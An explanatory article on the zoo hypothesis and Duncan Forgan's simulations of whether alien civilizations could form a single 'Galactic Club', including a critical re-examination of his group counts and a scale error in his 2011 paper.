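# Forgan's Galactic Club simulations and the zoo hypothesis

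## What is the zoo hypothesis, and could the first civilization have imposed it?

The zoo hypothesis is the proposal that alien civilizations exist but deliberately avoid contact with Earth. The astronomer John Ball put it forward in 1973 as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the mismatch between the expectation that technological civilizations are common and the lack of any sign of them. Its weak point is that it works only if every civilization able to contact Earth chooses not to. Whether civilizations across the galaxy could come to share such a policy depends partly on alien sociology, about which nobody has any data, and partly on how far apart the civilizations are and when they arise, which a computer can simulate.

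The astronomer Duncan Forgan has run several simulations of this kind. In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016, in print 2017), he found that civilizations scattered across the Milky Way usually split into several groups instead of forming one. The paper followed from a disagreement in 2011. That February, Thomas Hair of Florida Gulf Coast University suggested that the first civilization in the galaxy could have set a rule that all later ones inherited. Forgan replied in June that the rule would often have arrived too late.

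### The Fermi paradox and the zoo

The paradox takes its name from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" during a conversation at Los Alamos in 1950. Others later turned his question into an argument, and Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, credits David Viewing with the first explicit version, in 1975. The argument is roughly that planets are common, the laws of physics and chemistry are the same everywhere, and life appeared early in Earth's history, so life ought to be common too. Technology might be rare, since it took about four billion years longer to evolve here, but the average rocky planet in the galaxy is about 7 billion years old, while Earth is only about 4.5 billion. If technology usually takes as long as it did on Earth, a typical alien civilization should have a head start of about 2.5 billion years.

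Distance does not explain the silence very well either. Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began from what he called "Fact A", that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. He imagined a species that sends ships at a tenth of the speed of light to its hundred nearest stars, and whose colonies later send out ships of their own. The frontier would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years without pauses between voyages, or in about twice that time if the pauses were as long as the voyages. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, a review of the proposed answers, gives a wider range of 1 million to 100 million years, but even 100 million years is short compared with the age of the Earth. Hart concluded that humanity is probably the first civilization in the galaxy.

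The Fermi paradox does not arise if contact is unlikely. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (November 2026) describes a galaxy by eight parameters and counts any combination that gives contact a probability of 5 percent or less as a solution, since silence is then the expected outcome. In many of these combinations, intelligent life takes more than a billion years to emerge, or civilizations do not last long. The zoo hypothesis is meant for the other cases, in which the galaxy holds (or has held) plenty of civilizations and we should have encountered some of them by now.

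Ball proposed that in those cases the aliens know about us and stay away. In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), he allowed that intelligent life might be almost everywhere, and proposed that it has set Earth aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo. *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (Nielsen 2015) quotes the prediction he drew from this: "we shall never find them because they do not want to be found". The prediction is awkward because every failed search is consistent with it. Hart complained that nobody had suggested a scientific procedure for testing the idea. Ćirković groups it with other hypotheses in which the aliens' absence is only apparent, and calls the whole group "a council of despair".

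Ball's idea has several variants, which differ mainly in the motive for avoiding contact. The aliens might consider humans too primitive, think it dangerous to interfere with a young civilization, or want to study one as it develops. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) takes up a version in which they are waiting for humanity to make the first move. The best known variant is the interdict hypothesis, which Martyn Fogg published in 1987. In it, a ban, or interdict, forbids civilizations to contact us or reveal themselves, for their sake as well as ours.

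A ban suggests some body that agrees on it, usually called the "Galactic Club". The phrase comes from the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell's book *The Galactic Club* (1975), first published in 1974 by the Stanford Alumni Association. Writers on the subject use it for a community of civilizations in contact with one another, which newcomers such as humanity might one day join. Some authors have imagined this community as secretive. Centauri Dreams' *To Join the ‘Galactic Club’* (2010) describes an argument by David Schwartzman that a single old civilization, even one limited to slower-than-light travel, has had billions of years to place monitoring stations throughout the galactic disc. On that view, the Club almost certainly knows about Earth, and its silence must be a choice.

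### Why one dissenter is enough

Hart had seen the main difficulty by 1975, which is that an explanation based on what aliens want has to hold for every species at every stage of its history. He gave the example of inhabitants of a planet of the star Vega who had no interest in visiting Earth in 600,000 BC. Their descendants might have felt differently a thousand years later, or a thousand years after that. Even if the Vegans never changed, their indifference would not explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair. Hart pointed out that a mechanism that works 90 percent of the time is not enough, because aliens would have come in the remaining 10 percent of cases.

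The requirement that every civilization able to contact Earth chooses not to is now called uniformity of motive. Suppose that each civilization, independently of the others, has a 99 percent chance of keeping quiet for as long as it exists. With ten civilizations, the chance that all of them keep quiet is about 90 percent (0.99^10). With a thousand, it is about one in 23,000. The hypothesis was supposed to explain a crowded galaxy, but it becomes less plausible the more crowded the galaxy is. Crawford thinks that the answer to Fermi's question may come down to "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", where "nothing" means that technological civilizations have always been very rare. He leans toward rarity, and sees no reason why many civilizations would all keep the same rules for the zoo.

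Ćirković's review calls a solution to the Fermi paradox "soft" if it needs many separate causes that all happen to work in the same direction. Such a solution fails if even one civilization behaves differently. A "hard" solution relies on a small number of independent causes, such as a gamma-ray burst, a single flash of radiation that could cause mass extinctions on many planets across a large part of the galaxy. Nuclear self-destruction is soft because every civilization would have to destroy itself independently. Ćirković also classes the zoo and interdict hypotheses as soft because, he argues, they presume cultural uniformity on a very large scale.

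The arithmetic above treats the civilizations' choices as independent, but they might not be. If thousands of civilizations kept quiet because they had all learned the same rule from one source, the silence would have one cause instead of thousands, and the zoo hypothesis would be much stronger than it looks. But according to Forgan's *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, civilizations that share a rule must at least be in causal contact, meaning that signals can pass between them. They also need a Galactic Club to agree on the rule and a way to deal with those who break it. Hair suggested how civilizations might come to share a rule without negotiating it.

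### Hair's head start

Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, considered the possibility that all civilizations follow the lead of one particularly distinguished civilization, and he gave that role to the first to succeed. Later civilizations within its sphere of influence would develop under a rule it had already set, so they would not need to reach the same view of Earth independently. For this to be plausible, the first civilization needs time alone, and Hair estimated how much it would have had.

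Hair used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values many times to reveal the pattern in the results. The random values were arrival times, the moments when civilizations become able to send and receive interstellar signals, say by building their first radio telescopes. Hair assumed that arrival times follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, so that most civilizations arise around some average date and a few arise much earlier or later. Each run draws one arrival time per civilization, sorts them from earliest to latest, and subtracts each from the next to get the inter-arrival times. Hair made 100 runs for each setting, and varied the number of civilizations and the spread of the bell curve (its standard deviation).

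The gap between the first civilization and the second averaged 513.9 million years with only 100 civilizations in the galaxy, and still averaged 309.9 million years with 10,000. When Hair cut the spread of arrival times from 1,500 million years to 650 million, the average fell to 158.6 million, still more than twice the time since the dinosaurs died out.

Later gaps are much shorter. With a spread of 1,000 million years, the gap at the 5,000th arrival averaged 190,000 years. The earliest civilizations come from the thin left-hand tail of the curve, where arrivals are far apart, while the 5,000th of 10,000 comes from the peak, where they are close together. The first gap stays long even in a crowded galaxy because adding civilizations mostly fills in the middle of the curve.

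The exact numbers depend on the average arrival date and the spread, both of which Hair had to assume because nobody has observed the arrival of an alien civilization. The long first gap depends less on those assumptions, because any distribution with a thin early tail will tend to produce one. If civilizations instead became possible all at once, for instance because a galaxy-wide hazard ended, the early tail would be cut off and the first civilization could lose most of its lead.

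A head start gives the first civilization a long period in which no other civilization can contradict it, but the rule must still reach the others and stay in force among them. Hair left open how a norm could be maintained across light-years.

### Forgan's reply

Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, reran Hair's calculation with 10,000 runs per setting instead of 100 and found the same pattern of first gaps, the longest about 2 billion years. He objected that Hair had considered when civilizations arise but not where.

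Where civilizations arise matters because no ship or signal can travel faster than light. The Sun lies roughly 8 kiloparsecs (kpc) from the center of the Milky Way, and one kiloparsec is about 3,260 light-years. A message to Earth from a planet at the same distance on the far side of the center would have to travel 16 kpc, which takes about 52,000 years at the speed of light. If humanity had built its first radio telescope while the message was on its way, it would have worked out its own attitude to contact before the message arrived.

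Forgan turned this into a number, *H*, which he calculated for each civilization and the next one to arise:

*H* = *c*² × (inter-arrival time)² − (distance)²

Here *c* is the speed of light. Multiplied by the inter-arrival time, it gives the distance that light covers between the two arrivals, and the formula compares the square of that distance with the square of the actual separation. (It has the same form as the space-time interval in special relativity, which physicists use to decide whether one event can influence another.) The sign of the result carries the meaning:

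- If *H* is positive, the earlier civilization can get a signal to the later one before the later one becomes able to receive it.
- If *H* is zero, the signal arrives at exactly the moment the later civilization becomes able to receive it.
- If *H* is negative, the later civilization arises first and the signal comes too late.

A signal takes 32,600 years to travel between two civilizations 10 kpc apart. If the second civilization arises 100,000 years after the first, light has had time to travel about 31 kpc, and *H* is about +841 kpc². If it arises 20,000 years after, light has had time to travel about 6 kpc, and *H* is about −62 kpc².

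*H* stands for hegemony, Forgan's word for one culture's norms reaching every later civilization. He pictured it as a "chain of culture" in which the first civilization passes its norms to the second, the second to the third, and so on. Hegemony is total only if *H* is not negative at any link.

Forgan first tested this with what he called a toy model. Like Hair's model, it draws arrival times from a bell curve. The average is 13 billion years, with a spread of 1,500, 1,000 or 650 million years, and the populations range from 100 to 10,000 civilizations. The model places each civilization at random in a flat ring between 7 and 9 kpc from the galactic center. The ring represents the galactic habitable zone, the part of the disc that astronomers think most suitable for life, and the Sun sits near its middle. Each civilization's position is independent of its arrival time, and both are independent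 of the previous civilization's.

In all five settings of the toy model that Forgan tried, *H* jumped back and forth across zero from one civilization to the next, and its average was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *H* can fall below zero because two civilizations that arise close together in time may well lie on opposite sides of the ring. Among thousands of arrivals some pairs are almost bound to do so, and each such pair breaks the chain. Errors of scale in the paper affect how often and how far *H* drops below zero.

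To address the objection that a real galaxy is less random than this, Forgan ran two fuller simulations of the Milky Way. The program creates stars whose masses, ages, positions and chemical makeup follow the known statistics of the galaxy. It gives some of the stars planets, applies a hypothesis about where life can exist, and then follows each inhabited planet with equations that include chance. In these simulated galaxies, a civilization's arrival time is weakly linked to its distance from the center, because heavy elements, which planets need, build up over time and are more plentiful toward the center. Arrival time isn't linked to direction from the center, so two successive arrivals can still be far apart.

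Forgan ran each simulation 30 times. The "Rare Earth" simulation sets strict conditions for complex life and produces few civilizations. Gaps between arrivals reached about 300 million years, and the early links of the chain often held, but all 30 runs contained at least one negative *H*. The "baseline" simulation sets looser conditions and produces far more civilizations, and the longest gap in a typical run was about a million years. Forgan reported that in this simulation *H* was below zero for most of the galaxy's history and the chain never really formed. He also considered a stricter test in which a civilization must visit its successor in person, so the speed of its ships replaces the speed of light in the formula. At one hundred-thousandth of light speed, which he gave as humanity's record so far, a ship would travel about 1 kpc in 300 million years.

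The chain always broke, but a single unbroken chain is a strict requirement, because *H* compares each civilization only with the one immediately before it. Suppose the 40th civilization arises too soon to hear from the 39th, which is on the other side of the galaxy. It may still have heard from the 12th, which is closer and has been transmitting for much longer. If the 12th and the 39th keep the same rule, the 40th can still learn it. A broken link therefore shows only that the rule did not pass directly from one civilization to its successor, which may still have grown up with the rule.

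Forgan saw this and allowed for an exception. An early civilization that lasts long enough can repair breaks in the chain by directly contacting the civilizations that their immediate predecessors missed. This is close to what Hair had in mind, so Forgan's simulations do not rule out Hair's scenario, but they do show what it requires. A signal that passes a planet before anyone there has a receiver has no effect, so the first civilization must either still be transmitting when the second one arises or have left behind something that transmits for it. On Hair's averages, that means lasting for hundreds of millions of years, through the same long gap that looked like the first civilization's great advantage. Forgan judged such a long-lived early civilization improbable and concluded that the zoo hypothesis remains a soft solution, though he did not claim to have disproved it.

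Forgan expected several partial hegemonies instead of a single one, each covering the civilizations that an early culture had reached in time. For the zoo hypothesis, this would be little better than having no hegemony, since one group in favor of contact would end the silence just as one civilization would. The 2011 analysis followed civilizations only in order of arrival, so it could not count these groups, and Forgan left their number to later work.

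## How did Forgan's 2017 simulation work, and what did it find?

The *International Journal of Astrobiology* published Forgan's *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* online in November 2016 and in print in October 2017. Forgan examined how many groups civilizations form, how that number depends on when civilizations arise and how long they last, and under what conditions only one forms. He called a single group the Galactic Club and several groups Galactic Cliques.

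The members of a group are culturally connected. In the paper, this means that a civilization hears from an earlier one as soon as it builds a receiver, before it can develop its own norms about contact.

### The simulated galaxy

The model scatters civilizations at random through a ring-shaped galactic habitable zone, 6 to 10 kpc from the center of the Milky Way and 2 kpc thick. In 2011, Forgan used a narrower, flat ring of 7 to 9 kpc. The density of stars falls exponentially with distance from the center, by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 3 kpc, so stars are about 3.8 times as dense at the inner edge of the ring as at the outer edge.

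The simulation draws each civilization's arrival time and lifetime from bell curves. Forgan used a bell curve for arrival times because many separate factors influence when a civilization emerges, and the combined effect of many independent factors tends toward that shape (the central limit theorem). His more detailed simulations of the galaxy had also produced roughly this pattern. Lifetimes start when a civilization becomes able to communicate, so by this measure humanity is about a century old.

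The model has five settings: the number of civilizations, the average and spread of their arrival times, and the average and spread of their lifetimes. Forgan made 30 runs for each combination of settings. He varied the settings over a range he presumed was wider than the real galaxy allows, instead of trying to estimate their true values. He kept the average arrival time at 5,000 million years, which doesn't affect the groups because the calculation uses only the differences between arrival times.

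### Who is connected to whom

For any two civilizations, the model calculates their separation in space-time, *s*:

*s*² = *c*²Δ*t*² − (Δ*x*² + Δ*y*² + Δ*z*²)

Here *c* is the speed of light, Δ*t* is the difference between the two arrival times, and Δ*x*, Δ*y* and Δ*z* are the distances between the civilizations along three axes. The calculation is the same as *H* in the 2011 paper, except that Forgan now applied it to civilizations that had not arisen one after the other. A positive result again means that the earlier civilization's signal arrives in time.

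The formula doesn't account for whether the earlier civilization still exists when the later one arises. Forgan therefore added a second condition, that both civilizations must be able to communicate before either goes extinct.

An example from a later model shows why this condition matters. In *Monte Carlo estimation of the probability of causal contacts between communicating civilisations*, Lares, Funes and Gramajo (2020) imagined two civilizations 100 light-years apart that each last 50 years, with the second arising 80 years after the first. The first is gone by year 50, but its signals pass the second's planet from year 100 to year 150. The second lasts until year 130, so it can listen to the first for 30 years, but the first never learns that the second exists. Lares and colleagues counted this as a contact. Forgan's condition is stricter because it requires both sides to be able to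 communicate.

The model then sorts the civilizations into groups in five steps:

1. Put all the civilizations in order of arrival. The earliest becomes the "leader" of the first group.
2. Test every other civilization against this leader, from the earliest to the latest.
3. If a civilization is connected to the leader, add it to the leader's group.
4. If it is not connected, it starts a group of its own. The earliest civilization left over becomes the next leader.
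5. Test the other leftover civilizations against the new leader, and repeat until every civilization belongs to a group.

For each run, Forgan recorded the number of groups and their extent, meaning the greatest distance between any two members of the same group.

### An example with five civilizations

Suppose that five civilizations arise in a flat ring whose center is at (0, 0). The positions, dates and lifetimes below are invented.

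| Civilization | Position (kpc) | Arrival (year) | Lifetime (years) | End (year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 0) | 0 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| B | (−8, 0) | 30,000 | 100,000 | 130,000 |
| C | (0, 8) | 60,000 | 100,000 | 160,000 |
| D | (−7, −1) | 70,000 | 100,000 | 170,000 |
| E | (6, −3) | 400,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |

A arrives first and leads the first group, so the model tests the other four against it:

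- **B** is 16 kpc away, on the opposite side of the galaxy. Light covers only 9.2 kpc in the 30,000 years between the two arrivals, so *s*² is about −171 kpc². B is not connected to A.
- **C** is 11.3 kpc from A, and light has had time to cover 18.4 kpc. *s*² is about +211 kpc², and A still exists, so C joins A's group. A's signals had been passing C's planet for about 23,000 years before anyone there could receive them.
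- **D** is 15 kpc from A, and light has had time to cover 21.5 kpc. *s*² is about +235 kpc², and D joins A's group too.
- **E** is only 3.6 kpc from A and arises 400,000 years later, so *s*² is enormous, at about +15,000 kpc². But A died out 250,000 years before E arose. E fails the lifetime condition and stays out.

B and E are left over. B arrived earlier, so it leads the second group, and the model tests E against it. B has also been extinct for a long time when E arrives, so E forms a third group by itself. The result is three groups: A with C and D, B alone, and E alone. The groups are the same whether the lifetime condition requires only that two civilizations overlap in time or also that a reply can reach the leader before the leader dies out.

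D is only 1.4 kpc from B, and B's signals reached D's planet about 14,000 years before A's did. The model still puts D in A's group because it tests A first. C is also in A's group, so C and D share a group even though neither could have heard from the other by the time D arose.

Distance kept B out of A's group, and E didn't join because A went extinct too soon. If A had lasted 500,000 years, E would have joined it and there would have been two groups. If, in addition, B had arisen 25,000 years later, A's signals would have reached it in time, and all five civilizations would have formed a Galactic Club.

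### How many groups formed

Forgan first varied the number of civilizations. He set the average lifetime at 100,000 years, with a standard deviation of only 1,000 years, and tried three spreads of arrival times: 1 million, 10 million and 100 million years. (With a spread of 1 million years, about two-thirds of civilizations arise within 1 million years of the average date.)

The narrowest spread produced the fewest groups. With more than 1,000 civilizations, the number of groups leveled off at around 3, give or take 1. Forgan noted that a single group lies within three standard deviations of that average, so a Galactic Club was possible, though the typical outcome was still a few cliques. With a spread of 100 million years, there were as many groups as civilizations until there were more than 300 civilizations, which means almost none of them were connected.

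In crowded galaxies, the groups' extent approached 20 kpc, the full width of the habitable zone, and was similar for all three spreads. Groups that large have to overlap, as A's group does with B in the example. In Fox News' coverage of the paper, *Are aliens avoiding Earth?* (2016), Forgan said the groups were "actually pretty well-mixed in space", which he admitted was not what one would naively expect. Separation in space-time divides the groups, so neighboring planets can belong to different ones if their civilizations arose at different times.

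Forgan then varied the civilizations' lifetimes, keeping their number at 500 because the first set of runs had shown that the number of groups could become small above that level. He reported that a single group required an average lifetime of more than about 250,000 years for all three spreads of arrival times, and that it formed more easily when the spread was narrow. Variation in lifetimes around the average made little difference, except when arrivals were very spread out.

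Forgan compared this lifetime with the age of our species. The earliest *Homo sapiens* fossils, by the dating he used, are about 190,000 years old. If humanity is typical, and if typical civilizations last long enough to form a Galactic Club, we should expect to last roughly another 250,000 years, which would put us a little less than halfway through our existence. This figure assumes that the conditions for a Club are met, so it is not a forecast.

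He also considered a galaxy in which most civilizations are short-lived but an early one lasts exceptionally long, the exception he had allowed in 2011. In the new model, a low average lifetime with large variation still produced a fairly large number of groups. Forgan attributed this to the size of the galaxy, which allows groups to form far from even an ancient civilization before its signals arrive.

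### Why Hair's preference is reversed

In Hair's model, the first civilization needed widely spread arrivals to get the long head start that made it dominant. Forgan found that a narrow spread works better, because civilizations that last 100,000 years die out before such a head start ends. When arrivals are close together, more civilizations exist at the same time and can meet the lifetime condition. Forgan's widest spread, 100 million years, was also less than a sixth of Hair's narrowest.

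A narrow spread is hard to explain, though. The galaxy is billions of years old, and planets thousands of light-years apart would have to produce civilizations within a few million years of one another. Forgan thought this would most likely require what he called a global regulation mechanism, some process that synchronizes the biological clocks of distant planets.

The best known candidate is the gamma-ray burst. In *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence*, Annis suggested that each burst could cause a mass extinction on land throughout the galaxy, which would restart evolution toward intelligence. He estimated that bursts struck perhaps every 3 million years when the galaxy was young but now come about 220 million years apart. Intelligence needs roughly 200 million years to evolve from early land animals, so it has only recently had enough time between bursts. Annis concluded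 that civilizations may now be appearing in many parts of the galaxy at once.

Vukotić and Ćirković developed the idea in *On The Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology* (2007). They added up the risks from different kinds of catastrophe and argued that gamma-ray bursts should synchronize extinctions on habitable planets for at least part of the planets' histories. These extinctions would occur within about 10,000 years of each other, the time the radiation takes to travel between the planets.

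Forgan doubted that bursts could do this for the whole habitable zone. The zone is 20 kpc across, he wrote, while a burst can sterilize planets no more than a few kiloparsecs away, and researchers dispute how much damage it would do even at that range. Even synchronized extinctions would not be enough. Suppose a burst reset every planet at once, and intelligence then took 200 million years to evolve. For arrivals to have a spread of 1 million years, the time evolution took would have to match across all those planets to within about half a percent. Annis needed only a rough coincidence, within about 100 million years, which is as wide as the spread that produced the most groups in Forgan's runs.

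### The conclusions, and what the press made of them

Forgan drew three conclusions in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*:

- If civilizations typically last less than 1 million years, there are probably many groups.
- A single ancient, long-lived civilization can't unite the whole galaxy into one Club.
- If all civilizations can last much longer than 1 million years, a single Club can form, but only if they all arise quite close together in time.

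The million-year lifetime in these conclusions is longer than the 250,000 years Forgan reported for the runs with 500 civilizations, and the abstract gives "several millions of years". A Club needs long lifetimes under all three figures. Forgan again classed the zoo hypothesis as a soft solution. His conclusion applies to the groups as they first form, and the model doesn't cover later stages, when cliques might meet and negotiate or change their minds.

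Forgan said that the work "makes no predictions" about the number of intelligent civilizations in the Milky Way and can't show whether any exist. He described it as a controlled numerical experiment on whether civilizations could influence one another if they existed.

Forgan posted the paper online in September 2016, and some of the press coverage that followed treated the simulation's results as a minimum number of real civilizations. Fox News reported that an agreement to leave Earth alone was likely only if at least 500 civilizations existed and each had lasted more than a million years. Futurism's *Astronomer Tests Whether Earth Is Being Avoided By Alien Civilizations* likewise said that at least 500 civilizations "must exist" for the zoo hypothesis to be possible.

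Forgan chose 500 civilizations as the setting for the runs in which he varied lifetimes. He didn't repeat those runs with 50 civilizations or with 5,000, so they can't establish a minimum. Readers may have taken 500 as a minimum because his abstract says that the number of civilizations must be "relatively large" for a single Club. But he also argued in the paper that a very small population could make a Club more likely, because few civilizations would then lie at the far edges of the habitable zone, where signals take longest to arrive.

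Patel, in *It's Too Difficult for Intelligent Aliens to Ignore Humans*, described the grouping procedure correctly and didn't mention a minimum of 500. Like Futurism, however, he left out the condition that civilizations must arise close together in time, which made long lifetimes sound sufficient. Forgan included that condition when he spoke to Fox News. He said that the computer had not really "proved" anything, and that the results suggest a Galactic Club is most likely to form when many long-lived civilizations appear within a short time.

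## Is it the speed of light or short lifetimes that divides the galaxy?

Judging by the numbers in Forgan's model, short lifetimes are the main cause of the cliques. Forgan himself put them down mainly to distance, and in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* he called separation in space-time "the principal factor". The calculations below are not Forgan's, but they use his settings: a habitable zone 20 kpc across, lifetimes of 100,000 years, and arrival times with a spread of 1 million years or more.

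### Removing one cause at a time

Light crosses the full width of the zone in about 65,000 years. Two civilizations in the zone are about 10 kpc apart on average, so a typical signal between them takes about 33,000 years. The civilizations arise over a much longer period, about 6 million years even with the narrowest spread of arrival times, because 500 random draws from a bell curve usually span about six standard deviations.

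| Spread of arrival times (million years) | Time from first to last of 500 arrivals (million years) | Average wait between arrivals at the peak (years) | Civilizations alive at once at the peak, if each lasts 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 5,000 | 20 |
| 10 | about 60 | 50,000 | 2 |
| 100 | about 600 | 500,000 | 0.2 |

If the first civilization never died and never stopped transmitting, its signals would fill the zone after 65,000 years, and every civilization that arose later would hear them from the start and join its group. Only a civilization that arose within those 65,000 years could miss them, and few would arise that early. With 500 civilizations and the narrowest spread, the second arises about 300,000 years after the first on average. About nine in ten of those runs would end with a single group, as would almost every run with a wider spread.

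Suppose that civilizations die after 100,000 years, as in Forgan's runs, but that signals travel instantly. Distance no longer matters, but a leader can still recruit only the civilizations that arise during its own lifetime. It would take 60 leaders in a row to cover 6 million years, though long empty stretches near the beginning and the end would reduce the number to about 45. The galaxy would therefore still be split into dozens of groups, whereas making the first civilization immortal would usually unite it.

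The light delay adds groups when leaders are short-lived and the galaxy is crowded. With 1,000 civilizations and the narrowest spread of arrival times, a new civilization arises every 2,500 years at the peak. About 13 appear during the average travel time of a leader's signal, and they have to join or start other groups.

### Could one ancient civilization unite the galaxy?

The immortal civilization is an extreme case of a single ancient civilization uniting the galaxy, which Forgan thought he had ruled out. He based this on runs in which lifetimes were short on average but varied widely. But the program draws lifetimes independently of arrival times, so the longest-lived of 500 civilizations has only a 1 in 500 chance of also being the first. It will probably arise in the middle of the period, when many others do, and too late to influence the civilizations before it. A direct test would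 give the first civilization a long lifetime and leave the others short-lived.

Another problem with those runs is that a bell curve with a low average and a wide spread produces some negative lifetimes, and Forgan didn't explain how the program handles them.

The first civilization must last until the last one arrives, which takes about 6 million years with the narrowest spread of arrival times and 600 million with the widest. A civilization that lasted 1 million years would be ancient by human standards, but most of the others would arrive after it had ended. Hair's scenario is therefore possible in Forgan's model only if the first civilization survives for an extremely long time, as Forgan had argued in 2011.

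### The lifetime thresholds and the count of three groups

*The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* gives three different lifetimes as the requirement for a Club: 250,000 years, 1 million years and "several millions of years". Under the published grouping rule, every member must be connected to the leader, so the leader must outlast nearly the whole period of arrivals. "Several millions" is about right for the narrowest spread of arrival times and much too low for the others.

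An average lifetime of 250,000 years is too short for a Club with any of the three spreads. With the widest spread, a new civilization arises only every 500,000 years even at the peak, so one that lasts 250,000 years will usually die before the next appears. Forgan correctly wrote that the average lifetime "must exceed" this figure, but a Club needs a lifetime many times longer.

His count of about 3 groups, for more than 1,000 civilizations with the narrowest spread, is also hard to reproduce. About 95 percent of those civilizations arise within two standard deviations of the average date, a stretch of 4 million years. A leader lasts 100,000 years. Even if it kept recruiting for another 65,000 years after its death, while its last signals crossed the zone, there would be about 24 groups (4 million divided by 165,000), not counting the earliest and latest arrivals.

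One possible explanation is that the program let civilizations join a group through any member, not just the leader. A group would then end only when no new civilization arose for about 100,000 years, which in a crowded galaxy happens only near the beginning and the end. That would reduce the number of groups to roughly ten or fewer, much closer to 3. But the paper describes a test against the leader, so this is a guess. The lifetime setting could also be misprinted. The preprint gives it as 0.1 million years, and the journal version leaves out the unit.

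Forgan's code would settle the matter, but he didn't include it with the paper, and nobody appears to have published a correction or a replication. The closest thing to an independent check is the 2020 simulation by Lares and colleagues, who did release their code. They ran 158,546 simulations of a ring 7 to 9 kpc from the galactic center, using 5,204 combinations of settings. They counted contacts between civilizations rather than the number of groups, so their results can't confirm or refute the figure of 3. They found that contact depends more on how long civilizations last than on how many there are, and that large numbers don't easily make up for short lifetimes.

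Lares and colleagues also measured how many civilizations can receive another's signals as soon as they become able to listen. This is close to what Forgan meant by culturally connected. In their densely populated galaxies, first contact was most likely as soon as a civilization could listen. Somebody could adapt their program to sort civilizations into groups.

### The error of scale in the 2011 paper

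Forgan's earlier paper has a numerical problem too. In the "Rare Earth" simulation, he found values of *H* of about 2,000 kpc² among the early civilizations, and wrote that each could signal to its successor for about 50 million years before the successor could receive anything. The square root of 2,000 kpc² is about 45 kpc, which light covers in about 0.15 million years. He seems to have taken the square root and forgotten to divide by the speed of light, about 307 kpc per million years.

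The values of *H* also look wrong. A gap of 300 million years, the longest in that simulation, should give an *H* of more than 8 billion kpc². The longest gaps in the "baseline" simulation, about 1 million years, should give about 94,000 kpc², but Forgan reported that *H* was almost never much larger than zero there.

The toy model has the same problem. No two civilizations in its ring can be more than 18 kpc apart, so *H* can't fall below −324 kpc², but nothing limits how high it can rise. Its average should therefore be far above zero, not close to it. With a spread of 1,500 million years, the number of broken links should be roughly as follows:

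- With 100 civilizations, the chain breaks in only about 6 percent of runs.
- With 1,000 civilizations, an average run has about 6 broken links.
- With 10,000 civilizations, an average run has about 600 broken links.

So a crowded galaxy does break the chain, as Forgan said, but a sparse one usually wouldn't. His finding that the chain broke in all 30 "Rare Earth" runs needs to be rechecked with the correct scale.

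Much of the qualitative picture in both papers still holds. Short lifetimes produce many groups, probably more than Forgan reported. A Club forms more easily when civilizations last a long time and arise close together. His result for the widest spread also makes sense, because with 300 civilizations, a new one arises at most every 800,000 years or so, and civilizations that last 100,000 years will rarely meet. The figure of 3 groups is unreliable, and the claim about a single ancient civilization is wrong if that civilization comes first and keeps transmitting until the last one arrives.

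### Fixed stars, the outer edge and the human clock

Forgan's model keeps the stars fixed, but this simplification matters less than it seems to. Forgan acknowledged that real stars move, which changes the distances between civilizations. The Sun orbits the galaxy at about 220 kilometers per second, so in the 65,000 years light takes to cross the zone, it travels only about 50 light-years. Over hundreds of millions of years the stars change places, but they stay within the same ring.

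Forgan also thought that a few civilizations at the outer edge of the zone would be enough to prevent a Club in a large population. Moving the edge from 10 kpc to 15 kpc would raise the longest signal time from 65,000 years to about 98,000. But with civilizations arising over millions of years, a long-lived first civilization would still reach almost all the others in time.

His suggestion that humanity may be about halfway through its existence is more misleading, because he counted our lifetime from the first *Homo sapiens*, while lifetimes in the model start when communication begins. By that measure, we are only about 0.04 percent of the way through 250,000 years.

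The model also gives each civilization one unbroken lifetime. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) considers civilizations that collapse and recover, and describes them by their duty cycle, the fraction of their lifespan in which they are technologically active. If the first civilization went silent for 200,000 years in the middle of its life, any civilization that arose during the silence, except near its end, would develop its own norms before the signals resumed. A long total lifespan is therefore not enough for a Club if the silences are long.

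### Do civilizations overlap in time?

If lifetimes matter this much, civilizations may be unlikely to exist at the same time. Balbi (2017), in *The Impact of the Temporal Distribution of Communicating Civilizations on their Detectability*, pointed out that light crosses the galaxy in about 100,000 years, while the galaxy is about 10 billion years old. We can therefore hear from a civilization that arose much earlier than ours only if it lasted almost until now.

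Balbi simulated 10 million civilizations within 1,000 light-years of Earth and varied when they arose. He also considered a case in which a million had arisen there over the galaxy's history. For one of them to be detectable today, the average lifetime might need to be as short as 1,000 years or as long as 100 million, depending on the distribution of arrival times. This makes it hard to put a single number on the lifetime a Club requires.

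In *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, Balbi and Ćirković (2021) simulated a million technosignatures, or detectable signs of technology, that lasted up to a billion years. Those detectable from Earth had typically lasted at least a million years. If each sign lasted 1,000 years, about 10 million would have to have appeared within 1,000 light-years, or roughly one for every star system, for us to expect to detect one now. If each lasted a billion years, about 10 would be enough. Balbi and Ćirković considered it improbable that many civilizations exist at the same time and at a similar stage of development, which is what they meant by a "Galactic Club".

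Even civilizations that last a very long time may not overlap with their neighbors. Centauri Dreams' *On Ancient Stars (and a Thought on SETI)* (2024) describes a talk in which the astronomer Brian Lacki drew timelines for the Sun and the three stars of Alpha Centauri, with one civilization on each. He gave our civilization 10 million years, but it was still only a thin line on the Sun's timeline, unlikely to coincide with any of the others. A Club can draw on the whole galaxy rather than four stars, so its chances are better, but only if civilizations are common.

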